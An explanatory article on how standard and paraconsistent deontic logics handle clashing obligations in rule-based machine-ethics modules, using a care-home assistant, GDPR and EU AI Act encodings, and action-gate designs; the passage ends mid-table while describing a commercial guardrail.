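# Explosive and Paraconsistent Handling of Conflicting Obligations in Machine Ethics

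## Rules, obligations and clashes in a machine's ethics module

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents act in line with moral, legal and social standards. In one branch, designers write these standards as explicit rules in a formal language. The machine then uses a logic, which is a fixed set of inference steps, to derive what it must, must not and may do.

Rules that people write sometimes clash. For example, a confidentiality rule can forbid an act that an emergency rule requires. In classical logic, the kind taught in nearly every university logic course, a contradiction implies every statement, a property called explosion. Paraconsistent logics lack this property, so a contradiction has only limited consequences. The designers' choice of logic and what they add to it determine whether a badly drafted pair of rules affects only some of the machine's conclusions or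 makes all of them unreliable.

### Explicit rules and learned behaviour

Many artificial agents learn how to behave instead of following stated rules. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls the rule-based approach "top-down" and the learning approach "bottom-up". Bottom-up systems learn from large amounts of data, or by trial and error with penalties for forbidden acts. A rule-based system can infer duties that nobody stated, and people can inspect its reasons, but it does badly in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an act are unclear. A learning system copes better there, but nobody can guarantee what it has learnt or which norm it will favour when two conflict.

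In some hybrid designs, a symbolic component evaluates a learning agent's actions, and the evaluation feeds into the agent's reward. Others draw on the Jiminy architecture, which weighs the arguments of several stakeholders (the user, the police, the manufacturer) to decide which actions an agent may take. Explosion is a danger only for systems, or parts of systems, that make logical deductions. A network trained on inconsistent instructions may behave badly, but it does not derive conclusions from them step by step.

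*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, sets out several positions. Two of the four contributors, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, argue that explicit rules are indispensable and that machine learning alone cannot automate ethics, because ethical theories and codes consist of statements. For example, nobody can call a system unfair without some stated definition of fairness. This seems to show only that people need a stated standard to judge a machine, not that the machine must itself reason from that standard.

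### The parts of an ethics module

An ethics module is the part of a machine that checks or selects actions by reasoning from explicit rules. Its facts are statements about the present situation that come from sensors, records or people, and its rules lay down duties. A reasoner, often an automated theorem prover, draws conclusions from the facts and rules together. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu use ShadowProver, a theorem prover built for logics that can also express what agents know, believe and intend. An action gate then uses the reasoner's conclusions to allow, block or perform an act. One gate might allow an act unless the reasoner has derived a prohibition, while another might allow it only if the reasoner has derived a permission.

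Care of the elderly supplies realistic cases. Nallur and colleagues describe telepresence robots, which carry a camera and screen so that relatives or caregivers can be "present" from afar, and the trouble that arises when a caregiver needs to see a patient who is in the bedroom and expects privacy. A simpler case of the same sort will serve here. A care-home assistant holds the residents' medical records, and its ethics module contains two rules and one fact:

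- The assistant must not disclose a resident's medical record.
- If a resident's life is in danger, the assistant must disclose the record to the ambulance crew.
- A resident's life is in danger.

Let d stand for disclosing the record and e for the emergency. The ban covers disclosure to anyone, including ambulance crews, so d can be used in both rules. Let u stand for unlocking the medicine cabinet, an unrelated act that neither rule mentions.

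### Writing duties in symbols

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and related notions. Op means "it is obligatory that p", and the other notions are defined from it. Fp, "p is forbidden", is short for O¬p, where ¬ means "not". Pp, "p is permitted", is short for ¬O¬p, meaning there is no duty to refrain from p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces these definitions, or minor variants of them, back to Ockham and Leibniz. Applying them to the medical record gives four statements that are easy to mix up.

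| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Od | The assistant must disclose the record. |
| O¬d (the same as Fd) | The assistant must not disclose the record. |
| ¬Od | The assistant has no duty to disclose the record. |
| ¬O¬d (the same as Pd) | The assistant may disclose the record. |

The ban on disclosure is written O¬d. The emergency rule is a conditional obligation, a duty that applies only in stated circumstances. Logicians have two main ways of writing conditional obligations.

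The simpler way is e → Od, with the ordinary "if ... then" of classical logic. Given the fact e, the step to Od is immediate. Inferring the unconditional duty once its circumstance holds is called detachment, and with this notation it is nothing more than the everyday move from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". The module's reasoning then runs:

1. e → Od (rule)
2. e (fact)
3. Od (from 1 and 2, by detachment)
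4. O¬d (rule)

The notation has a known defect. A classical conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. When nobody is in danger, e → Od is true, but so are e → O¬d and e → Ou, which nobody laid down as rules. No unconditional duty follows from these while e is false, so the defect does not affect the assistant's conduct. It would matter more in a module that had to answer questions such as "what would you have to do in an emergency?"

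The other way is to treat the conditional duty as a single unit, O(d|e), read "d is obligatory given e", with the upright bar borrowed from conditional probability. On one early account, which ranks possible situations from better to worse, O(d|e) is true when the assistant discloses the record in all the best situations containing an emergency. Detachment is then disputed. The best emergencies may all include disclosure while the best situations overall contain no emergency and no disclosure. If an emergency does occur, O(d|e), O¬d and e are all true, but Od does not follow.

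Critics object that a conditional duty is useless if nobody can ever detach anything from it. Many defenders of the notation answer with a restricted rule: Od follows from O(d|e) once e is settled, meaning that nobody can any longer make it false. The resident has already collapsed, so e is settled and the rule yields Od. If the ban on disclosure still stands then, lines 3 and 4 conflict just as before. The plainer notation, e → Od, is therefore good enough for this case.

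### A conflict that is not yet a contradiction

The module has now derived Od and O¬d. These obligations conflict because the assistant cannot fulfil both, but they are not a contradiction. A contradiction consists of a statement and its own negation, and the negation of Od is ¬Od, not O¬d. Similarly, a person can want to leave a party and also want not to leave, but it is a contradiction to say that the same person both wants to leave and lacks that desire.

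To get from the conflict to a contradiction takes a further principle, principle D, which classical deontic logic writes Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, then its opposite is not. With D the derivation continues:

5. Od → ¬O¬d (principle D)
6. ¬O¬d (from 3 and 5)

Line 6 is the negation of line 4. Under the definitions, the assistant is both permitted and forbidden to disclose the record.

D is an axiom of standard deontic logic (SDL), the most studied system in the field. In SDL, something is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable situation, and SDL assumes that at least one such situation exists. If Od and O¬d were both true, the assistant would have to both disclose and not disclose in that situation, which is impossible. D amounts to the assumption that it is always possible to meet every obligation.

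Whether to accept D depends largely on what O means. If Op is a final verdict, reached after weighing everything, D is hard to deny. But the formulas in an ethics module usually come straight from a rule book, where Op means only that some rule in force requires p. On this reading, D implies that the people who wrote the rules never require incompatible things, which can be false.

Designers can also adopt D without noticing, for example by having a module classify every act as exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, under the usual definitions, this classification is equivalent to D, since "exactly one" rules out an act that is both obligatory and forbidden.

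The principle has an odd consequence for the care home before any emergency happens. By D, O¬d implies ¬Od. In classical logic, ¬Od and e → Od imply ¬e, so the two rules, as written, imply that no resident's life is in danger.

### Equal rules, exceptions and broken duties

Three different situations can produce formulas that look like Od and O¬d, and a module that cannot tell them apart will handle at least two of them incorrectly.

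Sometimes two rules of equal standing conflict. Suppose you have promised Jones that you will meet him now, and you have also promised Smith that you will not meet Jones now. You will break one of these promises whatever you do.

Sometimes a general rule has an exception that everybody understands. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and your child starts choking and needs to go to the hospital, your duty to the child overrides your promise, and few people would say afterwards that you wronged your friend. Laws also have many such exceptions, many of them unwritten.

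Sometimes a duty arises because someone has broken another one. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Prakken and Sergot give the example of rules for a holiday cottage: there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. An owner who puts up a white fence has done the second-best thing but has still broken the ban on fences. In the care home, a rule that the assistant must report any wrongful disclosure would also be a contrary-to-duty obligation.

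The cottage rules are sensible, but they can produce a conflict when formalized. Let f be "there is a fence" and w "there is a white fence", and write the rules as O¬f and f → Ow. If someone builds a fence, f is true and detachment gives Ow. A white fence is a fence, so w implies f. In SDL, a duty extends to whatever its content logically implies (a principle called inheritance), so Ow gives Of. The module now holds both O¬f and Of, so it would conclude that there must not be a fence and that there must be one, although the drafters never required a fence.

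In *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (1996), Prakken and Sergot argue against repairing this by treating the white-fence rule as an exception to the ban. They object that non-monotonic logics, in which new information can invalidate an earlier conclusion, cannot distinguish a duty that gave way from one that someone violated. In *Cancelling and overshadowing* (1995), van der Torre and Tan draw a related distinction between an obligation cancelled by another conditional duty and one merely overshadowed by a violation. The difference matters in practice because a module that treated the white fence as an exception would record the owner as blameless. The literature does not always classify these cases the same way; for example, the survey *Detachment in Normative Systems* lists the cottage regulations among its examples of dilemmas.

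The care-home example is not a contrary-to-duty case, because a resident's collapse breaches none of the assistant's duties. Most people would read it as an exception in which confidentiality gives way to an ambulance crew, but the formulas don't include that exception. O¬d is unconditional, and the reasoner has only the formulas, so it treats the two rules as having equal priority. The clash would not have arisen if the designers had written the ban as ¬e → O¬d. Such clashes usually get into a rule book because the designers did not foresee them, as happened here.

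### What follows from a contradiction

Once principle D has turned the conflict into a contradiction, classical explosion applies. From lines 4 and 6, a classical reasoner can derive Ou (the assistant must unlock the medicine cabinet), Fu (it must not), or that the resident is in perfect health. Dropping D does not solve the problem, because Ou still follows from a conflict of obligations by the other principles of SDL, without an intermediate contradiction, a result called deontic explosion.

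A paraconsistent logic, by contrast, is any logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Many otherwise dissimilar systems share this property, so there is no single paraconsistent treatment of the care home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) distinguishes the property from dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, and using a paraconsistent logic does not commit anyone to that view. A designer can think that O¬d and ¬O¬d cannot both be correct and still want a reasoner that does not conclude Ou from them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, an inconsistent theory may need repair without being absurd.

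This view has a practical motive in computing. Large stores of information pick up inconsistencies from data-entry mistakes and from combining several sources, and so would a rule base assembled from privacy law, hospital policy and a manufacturer's manual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that techniques for cleaning such stores cannot guarantee success, since no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood. This limit matters little for a rule base as small as the care home's, because the formulas are simple enough for a program to test every case. The greater difficulty is that the two rules are consistent, even with D, as long as nobody is in danger. A check of the rules alone would find no contradiction, and one would appear only when e was added to the facts.

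## How one clash makes everything obligatory in classical logic

Once the facts include e, the care-home assistant's ethics module contains both Od and O¬d. Ou, the duty to unlock the medicine cabinet, then follows in two ways. The first uses principle D, and the same method proves any statement. The second doesn't use D and works for every duty, but only for duties.

### The proof with principle D

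With D, the module has already derived a contradiction, and two more steps lead to Ou. The symbol ∨ means "or".

1. O¬d (the ban)
2. ¬O¬d (from Od, by principle D)
3. O¬d ∨ Ou (from 1)
4. Ou (from 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism)

Line 3 holds because a true statement stays true when someone adds "or something else" to it. Disjunctive syllogism is the step from "p or q" and "not p" to q. Since Ou first appears in line 3, any other statement could take its place, such as O¬u or "the resident is in perfect health". Only line 2 uses principle D. Lines 3 and 4 are classical explosion, and the same steps would work on any contradiction.

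### The proof without principle D

Aggregation joins two duties into one, so Op and Oq give O(p∧q), where ∧ means "and". The proof also uses inheritance, the principle that turned the duty to have a white fence into a duty to have a fence.

1. Od (the emergency rule, by detachment)
2. O¬d (the ban)
3. O(d∧¬d) (from 1 and 2, by aggregation)
4. (d∧¬d) → u (classical logic)
5. O(d∧¬d) → Ou (from 4, by inheritance)
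6. Ou (from 3 and 5)

Line 4 is an "if ... then" statement about acts, and it is true in classical logic because its "if" part can never be true. It does not claim that the assistant both discloses and withholds the record. Aggregation creates the trouble by turning two duties that the assistant could fulfil separately into one duty that nobody could fulfil.

The usual presentation of SDL adds to classical propositional logic the axiom K, O(p→q) → (Op→Oq), the axiom D, and the rule of necessitation, which puts O in front of any logical truth. SDL is also called KD, after its two axioms. Aggregation and inheritance are not on this list, but both follow from K and necessitation. If p → q is a logical truth, necessitation gives O(p→q), and K then gives Op → Oq, which is inheritance. For aggregation, p → (q → (p∧q)) is a logical truth, so inheritance takes Op to O(q → (p∧q)), and K takes that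 and Oq to O(p∧q). The whole proof therefore still works if a designer deletes D from SDL.

Without D, however, the module's rules and facts remain consistent. They can all hold in a model with a single situation, where a resident's life is in danger, the assistant withholds the record, and no situation counts as acceptable. Within SDL, only D rules out this last feature. "p holds in every acceptable situation" is then true for every p, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room without unicorns. Od, O¬d, Ou and O¬u all hold, and nothing is permitted. So the reasoner cannot derive that the resident is in perfect health, nor can it derive ¬Ou.

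Deleting D removes the contradiction, but one clash still makes everything obligatory. A program that looks only for contradictions would therefore accept a rule base that requires every act and its opposite. To catch the fault, it would have to look for something else, such as a proof of O(d∧¬d).

### What each principle contributes

The proof without D relies on aggregation, inheritance and classical explosion. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) point out in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* that any logic must weaken at least one of these three to avoid deriving every duty from a clash.

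| Principle | What it contributes | Logics that give it up or restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Merges Od and O¬d into O(d∧¬d) | Logics in which two duties do not always combine |
| Classical explosion | Supplies (d∧¬d) → u | Paraconsistent deontic logics |
| Inheritance | Carries the duty from d∧¬d to u | Lou Goble's DPM logics |

In the DPM logics, the step from Op to Oq needs the extra premise Pp, which means that no duty opposes p. These logics make every logical truth obligatory, including ¬(d∧¬d), so the premise never holds when p is d∧¬d, and line 5 fails.

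Goble's system DPM.1 keeps aggregation in full, so it still derives O(d∧¬d) from the clash. This conflicts with the Kantian idea that "ought implies can", written as ¬O(d∧¬d). If a designer adds that formula as an axiom, the clash again produces a contradiction and everything follows, much as it did with D. Goble's DPM.2 avoids this by also restricting aggregation.

An obvious repair is to allow aggregation only for duties that the assistant can fulfil together. This blocks O(d∧¬d), but it does not protect the medicine cabinet:

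1. Od (the emergency rule, by detachment)
2. O(d∨u) (from 1, by inheritance)
3. O¬d (the ban)
4. O((d∨u)∧¬d) (from 2 and 3, by restricted aggregation)
5. Ou (from 4, by inheritance)

The restriction allows line 4, since the assistant can unlock the cabinet while withholding the record. Strasser and colleagues list this as a weaker form of explosion, in which a clash makes everything obligatory except logical impossibilities. They credit Goble with showing that many logics with restricted aggregation are not tolerant enough. They also reject logics in which a clash yields "Oq or O¬q" for every q, since no act would then be optional.

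### The data-protection experiment

Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, reproduced the explosion on a computer with rules from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a classical logic that allows general statements about properties as well as objects.

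Benzmüller and Parent translated SDL into HOL by treating each formula as a property of possible situations. SDL's account of duty in terms of acceptable situations carries over directly, and programs written for HOL can reason in SDL without modification. One of these, the model finder Nitpick, searches for a small situation in which all the premises are true. If it finds one, the premises are consistent. Isabelle/HOL can also pass a question to several automated theorem provers.

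The scenario had four premises:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. It must keep the data, provided that it processes them lawfully.
4. It has processed some data unlawfully.

Premises 1 and 2 come from the GDPR. Benzmüller and Parent added premise 3, a duty that might arise from, say, a contract with a customer. Premise 4 is a fact about the case. They also included an unrelated statement, "kill the boss", to test whether the reasoner would derive that it was obligatory.

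Benzmüller and Parent asked five questions in SDL, then asked them again in José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic deontic logic, which is built around conditional obligations O(p|q). They defined Op in the new logic as O(p|⊤), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. This let them keep the premises exactly as they were and change only which logic the file imported.

| Question | SDL | Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic |
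|---|---|---|
| Do the premises have a model? | Nitpick found none | Nitpick found one |
| Do they imply a falsehood? | Yes, according to the provers CVC4, Spass, E and Z3 | The provers found no proof |
| Must the company erase the data? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it not erase them? | Yes | No, Nitpick found a counterexample |
| Must someone kill the boss? | Yes | No |

Nitpick searches only finite models, so its failure to find one in SDL would not by itself show that the premises were inconsistent. The four provers showed the inconsistency by deriving a falsehood. Benzmüller and Parent concluded that a reasoner based on SDL can become "a dangerously irrational entity" when somebody breaks a rule.

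To see where the contradiction comes from, let c mean that the company complies with the law in processing the data, and r that it erases them. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, later published a fuller encoding of the same scenario. In simplified form, the derivation runs:

1. Oc (premise)
2. ¬c → Or (premise)
3. O(c → ¬r) (premise)
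4. ¬c (premise)
5. O¬r (from 1 and 3, by K)
6. Or (from 2 and 4, by detachment)

From lines 5 and 6, either of the explosion proofs leads to a duty to kill the boss.

The machine-made proofs from 2019 contain both kinds of explosion. In their example, the data belong to a man called Peter, and the unrelated question is whether someone must kill a woman called Mary. The proof of a falsehood uses D as a premise, but the proof that someone must kill Mary does not. Deleting D from the logic would therefore have left the duty to kill Mary in place, although Nitpick would have had no contradiction to detect.

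### What the experiment tests

The data-protection case is a contrary-to-duty scenario, like the holiday cottage with the white fence. The duty to erase arises only because the company has broken the duty to process the data lawfully. Most people would find the four premises compatible and would say that this company must erase the data. The premises clash only when written in SDL, which cannot express that a duty to keep the data applies only if the company has complied with the law.

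So the SDL run shows that a particular encoding of sensible rules is inconsistent. It does not show what to do about the care home, where the ban and the emergency rule really do require opposite things. If the designers kept the emergency rule as e → Od but replaced SDL with Carmo and Jones's logic, both Od and O¬d would still follow.

The clash would then spread in that logic too. Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, lists the conditions that Carmo and Jones place on duties, and they are strong enough for the five-line proof with restricted aggregation. Duties combine whenever it is possible to fulfil them together. Inheritance is not on the list, but it follows from two other conditions:

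- A duty carries over to narrower circumstances as long as someone can still fulfil it there. So Od gives O(d|d∨¬u).
- A duty under some circumstances implies a general duty either to fulfil it or to be outside those circumstances. So O(d|d∨¬u) gives O(d∨u).

The rest of the proof goes through, and Ou follows as long as it is possible to unlock the cabinet.

This also weakens the result of the 2018 rerun. Its premises imply Oc, O(c → ¬r) and Or, which nobody can fulfil together, so every possible act again becomes obligatory. Nitpick could refute the duty to kill the boss only with a model in which the boss is not killed in any situation, which the premises allowed. If Benzmüller and Parent had added the premise that someone could kill the boss, the duty would have followed. The rerun shows that the premises no longer imply a falsehood and do not, as they stand, imply a duty to kill the boss,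 but it does not show that the new logic stops the clash from making unrelated acts obligatory.

Benzmüller and Parent said they used the one-place duty Op only for illustration. In a dyadic logic it is more natural to write premise 2 as O(r|¬c), which does not add an unconditional duty to erase to the others. Benzmüller and colleagues also mention that Kjos-Hanssen pointed out a limitation of Carmo and Jones's logic. Carmo and Jones published a revision of it in 2022.

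### Later work with LogiKEy

In their 2019 paper, Benzmüller and colleagues named the approach LogiKEy and set out a method with three layers: logics at the bottom, ethical or legal rules in the middle, and applications at the top. They picture an "ethical reasoner" that assesses the actions an AI planner suggests before the system carries them out, which is an ethics module in the sense used here. If the rules produce bad results, a designer can go back and replace the logic itself.

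The same paper includes a study of Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller verified the argument by computer, using an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic, and repaired some minor faults in it. In later work by other researchers, *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) applies the framework to checking the reasoning of language models, with SDL as one of the available logics, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) presents it as a teaching method.

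Benzmüller and colleagues also ran the data-protection scenario in two other logics, but rewrote the rules to suit each one. One was Lennart Åqvist's system E (unrelated to the prover E), which uses the "best situations" reading of O(p|q). There they wrote all three duties as conditional ones. Nitpick found a model of the rules and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary, and the provers could not derive a falsehood within their time limit.

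The rewriting matters because keeping the SDL formulas and reading Op as O(p|⊤) would have required the best situations overall to satisfy Oc, O(c → ¬r) and Or at once, which no situation can do. System E allows there to be no best situation, so the premises would have been consistent, but every act would have been obligatory. Deleting D from SDL has the same result.

The other logic was input/output logic, which treats a rule as a pair, "if this, then that", and determines which rules the facts trigger. In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre encoded the duty to keep the data as a rule that only lawful processing triggers. The processing was unlawful, so that rule was not triggered. CVC4 and Spass took only milliseconds to prove the duty to erase, and Nitpick found counterexamples to the two unwanted conclusions. In the care home, however, the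 facts would trigger both rules. Their simple version of input/output logic also adds all the classical consequences of the duties it collects, so d and ¬d together would again yield u.

### The EU AI Act

Lawniczak repeated the comparison in her master's thesis with the EU's AI Act, working from the 2021 draft. Her main example came from Article 16, and she arranged it in the same form as the data-protection rules:

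1. High-risk AI systems must comply with the Act's requirements.
2. If a system does not comply, the provider must inform the authorities.
3. If it does comply, the provider must not inform the authorities.
4. A particular high-risk system does not comply.

In SDL, Nitpick found no model, and the provers derived a falsehood. They also derived a duty to inform the authorities, a duty not to inform them, and a duty for the AI system to "kill everyone". In Carmo and Jones's logic, Nitpick found a model and a counterexample to the duty not to inform. The provers derived the duty to inform but found no proof of the duty to kill everyone. Here too, the premises did not state that killing everyone was possible. In Nitpick's model, which has two possible situations, everything true in at least one of them is obligatory.

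Premise 3 does not appear in the Act. Lawniczak inferred it, and without it there would be no contradiction. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) use a similar premise in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* for Article 20, under which a provider must take corrective action if a system breaks the rules. They acknowledge a suggestion that "need not" might be a better reading than "must not" for providers whose systems comply. If the premise means only that a compliant provider has no duty to act, the rules are consistent even in SDL. So at least part of the contradiction came from how the researchers filled a gap in the legal text.

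SDL worked well for provisions where nobody had broken a rule. Lawniczak encoded parts of Article 5, which prohibits certain AI practices, and the provers derived a prohibition where one applied. When she left out some of the facts, Nitpick correctly found a counterexample. The results were less clear for rules about which person or organisation must act. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller report that Nitpick could not find a model for a logic that combined time, action and duty. They suspect that the logic has only infinite models, in which case Nitpick could never confirm that a set of rules written in it was consistent.

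The part of Lawniczak's work closest to the care home concerns an exception in Article 5, which forbids the police to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for certain purposes. She wrote this as two rules, a prohibition for uses that are not strictly necessary and a separate rule for those that are. SDL handled the pair without contradiction, and the prohibition applied only where it should. Writing the confidentiality rule as ¬e → O¬d fixes the conflict in the same way. Lawniczak notes that this works only if somebody states every exception explicitly, and she suggests non-monotonic logic for cases where that is impractical.

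## What a machine does when its rules imply everything

The assistant can prove that it must unlock the medicine cabinet without unlocking it, because its action gate determines what it does. With the same conflicting rules, one gate lets the assistant do anything and another stops it from doing anything.

### Five action gates

Five simple designs cover most of the possibilities:

- The permission gate allows an act only if the module can prove that the act is permitted.
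- The prohibition gate allows an act unless the module can prove that the act is forbidden.
- The duty gate performs whatever the module can prove to be obligatory.
- The search gate looks for a course of action that fulfils every duty, and the assistant follows it.
- The consistency gate checks the rules and facts for a contradiction. If it finds one, the assistant stops. Otherwise another gate takes over.

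On an ordinary day, the care-home module has one duty, to keep the record confidential, and no rule about the cabinet. The permission gate keeps the cabinet locked because nothing proves that unlocking it is permitted, while the prohibition gate would let the assistant unlock it because nothing proves that doing so is forbidden. The duty gate takes no action on the cabinet. The search gate accepts any course of action that keeps the record confidential, and the consistency gate finds no contradiction.

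Then a resident collapses, and e joins the facts.

### The clash with principle D

In SDL the module can now prove every statement, including Pu, so the permission gate lets the assistant unlock the cabinet it kept locked a moment earlier. The gate would also let the assistant switch off the fire alarm.

Fu is provable too, so the prohibition gate blocks unlocking the cabinet and every other act, including harmless ones such as reading out the lunch menu.

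For the duty gate, the module can prove both Ou and O¬u, so the outcome depends on which proof the reasoner finds first, or on the order in which the program checks possible acts. The same program will usually do the same thing when run again on the same input. But a change that ought to make no difference, such as listing the rules in another order or installing a newer prover, could reverse what the assistant does.

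The search gate has four possible courses of action: disclose or withhold the record, with the cabinet locked or unlocked. Each breaks either the duty to disclose (Od) or the duty not to (O¬d), so the gate finds no permissible action. These two duties are enough to rule out every option without explosion.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoding that would produce this result. Answer set programming (ASP) is a rule language whose solver returns answer sets, the consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. The encoding treats an obligation as a constraint that excludes any answer set in which it goes unfulfilled. The emergency rule would therefore exclude every answer set that contains an emergency but no disclosure, and the ban would exclude every answer set that does not explicitly rule out disclosure. The solver never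 accepts a statement together with its explicit negation, so in an emergency no answer set remains. Designers then have to be careful about what they ask, because u trivially belongs to every answer set when there are none.

The consistency gate finds the contradiction and stops the assistant. A program that stops for this reason can also help people find the fault. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system in which a language model writes access-control policies, deletes conditions from a contradictory set one at a time until the set is minimal, so that removing any one condition would make the rest consistent. It can then halt and report that set.

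### The clash without principle D

If the designers delete D, the module can still prove Ou and O¬u, but they no longer produce a contradiction. The prohibition, duty and search gates behave as before. The permission gate now blocks every act, the opposite of what it did with D, because O¬u is the negation of Pu and the module can therefore refute Pu.

If the consistency gate does not also check for a proof of O(d∧¬d), it passes the rules, and another gate then acts on a set of conclusions in which everything is obligatory.

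| Gate | No emergency | Clash, with D | Clash, without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Keeps the cabinet locked | Allows every act | Blocks every act |
| Prohibition | Allows the assistant to unlock the cabinet | Blocks every act | Blocks every act |
| Duty | Leaves the cabinet alone | Depends on the order of proofs | Depends on the order of proofs |
| Search | Finds a course of action | Finds none | Finds none |
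| Consistency | Lets the rules through | Stops the assistant | Lets the rules through to another gate |

The last column is correct only if no rule grants a permission. Without D, a rule base containing only duties and facts never proves that anything is permitted, because those duties and facts can all be true together in a model with no acceptable situations. The permission gate would therefore have blocked everything on ordinary days as well. To make the gate usable, the designers would have to add permissions, such as one allowing the assistant to unlock the cabinet if a nurse asks.

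If they add this rule and a nurse asks during the emergency, the module derives Pu from the new rule and O¬u from the clash. These contradict each other, so classical explosion returns even without D, and the permission gate again allows everything. If no nurse has asked, the module stays consistent, but it can prove that no nurse has asked regardless of what is happening at the medicine cabinet.

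### The claim that the machine could do anything

Peterson (2020), in *How to Act?*, argues that a logic for normative reasoning must avoid deontic explosion, because otherwise artificial agents "would be allowed to do anything" when norms conflict. In the table, only one of the ten results after the clash supports this, the permission gate with D. In most of the others, the assistant does nothing.

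The quoted claim conflates being obligatory with being permitted. Deontic explosion makes every act obligatory, but inferring that an obligatory act is permitted requires principle D. Without D, a conflict between obligations makes every act obligatory and none permitted. Adding D makes every act permitted, but every act is also forbidden, so a machine is free to do anything only if its gate checks for permissions and ignores prohibitions. The practical danger is therefore narrower than the quotation suggests, but it is still real, because a well-known proposal for ethical robots uses such a gate.

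### Robots that act only on provable permission

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that robots should take a meaningful action only if they can prove that it is at least permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. Robots must also perform their obligatory actions, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". Overseers choose an ethical code and write it in the logic, together with general knowledge about time and action and facts about the place where the robot works. If the automated methods give no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults humans.

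The proposal is attractive because a proof covers cases that nobody tested and a missing proof makes the robot cautious. With a prohibition gate, a missing proof lets the robot go ahead.

Bringsjord and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit with two robots. One could end a patient's life support so that five other people receive organs, and the other could delay a patient's expensive pain medication to save money. The researchers wrote four ethical codes, ranging from harshly utilitarian to benevolent, and checked whether each one implied the best outcome, in which neither robot does these things. Only the most benevolent code did, so that is the one they would install.

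A self-contradictory code would pass the same test. Bringsjord and colleagues say that overseers may blend ethical theories, such as utilitarian rules for the dosage of painkillers and duty-based rules for mercy killing. If somebody merged the harshest code in their example with the most benevolent one, the first robot would have a duty to end the life support and a duty not to. The example also assumes that robots carry out their obligations, so the robot would both end the life support and not end it. In classical logic, the merged code then implies the best outcome, as the test requires. It also implies the worst outcome, which the test does not rule out.

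Consulting humans would not help either. The robot turns to its overseers when it has no verdict, whereas an exploded code provides a verdict on every question. To withstand a clash, the proposal would need at least one of these additions:

- The robot could look for a proof that the act is forbidden as well as a proof that it is permitted, and treat two successful proofs as no verdict.
- It could accept a proof of permission only after a program had found a model of the rules and facts, which would show that they were consistent.

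The second addition would need no new kind of tool, because the interactive software that Bringsjord and colleagues require can already query both theorem provers and model finders. But with either addition, a clash over one medical record would suspend the robot entirely, because every act would have two proofs and no act would have a model. To keep the robot working on unrelated tasks, the designers would also need a logic that confines the clash.

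Bringsjord and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty. They give four statements about a surgeon who fails to perform an operation he ought to perform. The statements are plainly compatible but contradictory in SDL. This is a contrary-to-duty case with the same structure as the data-protection rules. They write that any logic-based control system for robots would have to handle such situations, and that they were working on suitable logics. They do not discuss two rules that actually require opposite things.

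### Why explosion can stay hidden

A conflict in a rule base can go unnoticed for years. In the care home, tests will pass if they never include an emergency. Even after the conflict arises, a program may not find the proofs that explosion makes possible.

Many automated provers answer a question by assuming the opposite and searching for a contradiction. If the rules and facts already contradict each other, the prover may find that contradiction and report that it has proved the answer, although the question played no part in the proof. This should happen quickly with a rule base as small as the care home's. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a code, its background knowledge and its facts would come to at most four million formulas. With a rule base near that size, a prover with a time limit might spend all its time on other formulas and return no proof.

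If the prover runs out of time before it derives Pu or Fu, the machine appears to work normally. The permission gate keeps the cabinet locked because the prover has not derived Pu, and the prohibition gate allows the assistant to unlock the cabinet because the prover has not derived Fu. Both gates would give the same results on a day without an emergency. A faster computer or a longer time limit could change the machine's behaviour even if its rules stayed the same.

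Other provers work backwards from the question and use only rules that could help to answer it. Such a program would never use the rules about medical records to answer a question about the cabinet. This limits the damage in practice, but it depends on the search method, not the logic, so the designers cannot rely on it if they replace the prover.

One precaution is to record which rules each proof uses. A proof that the assistant may unlock the cabinet should be suspect if it relies only on rules about medical records. Another is to look for possible clashes before deployment. *VEPA* (2026), a framework for policies that govern the actions of language-model agents, checks each pair of rules with opposite decisions and rejects the policy if any possible event could satisfy the conditions of both. In the care home, this test would find the clash before the emergency happened.

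### What a commercial guardrail returns

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a guardrail of this general kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a written policy, such as a company's rules on parental leave. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps. Several language models translate the question and answer into logical statements, and then an SMT solver compares these with the policy's rules. An SMT solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together.

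The main results correspond to two questions: whether the answer could be true, and whether it could be false, given the rules and what the user has said.

| Result | Could be true | Could be false |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | Yes | No |
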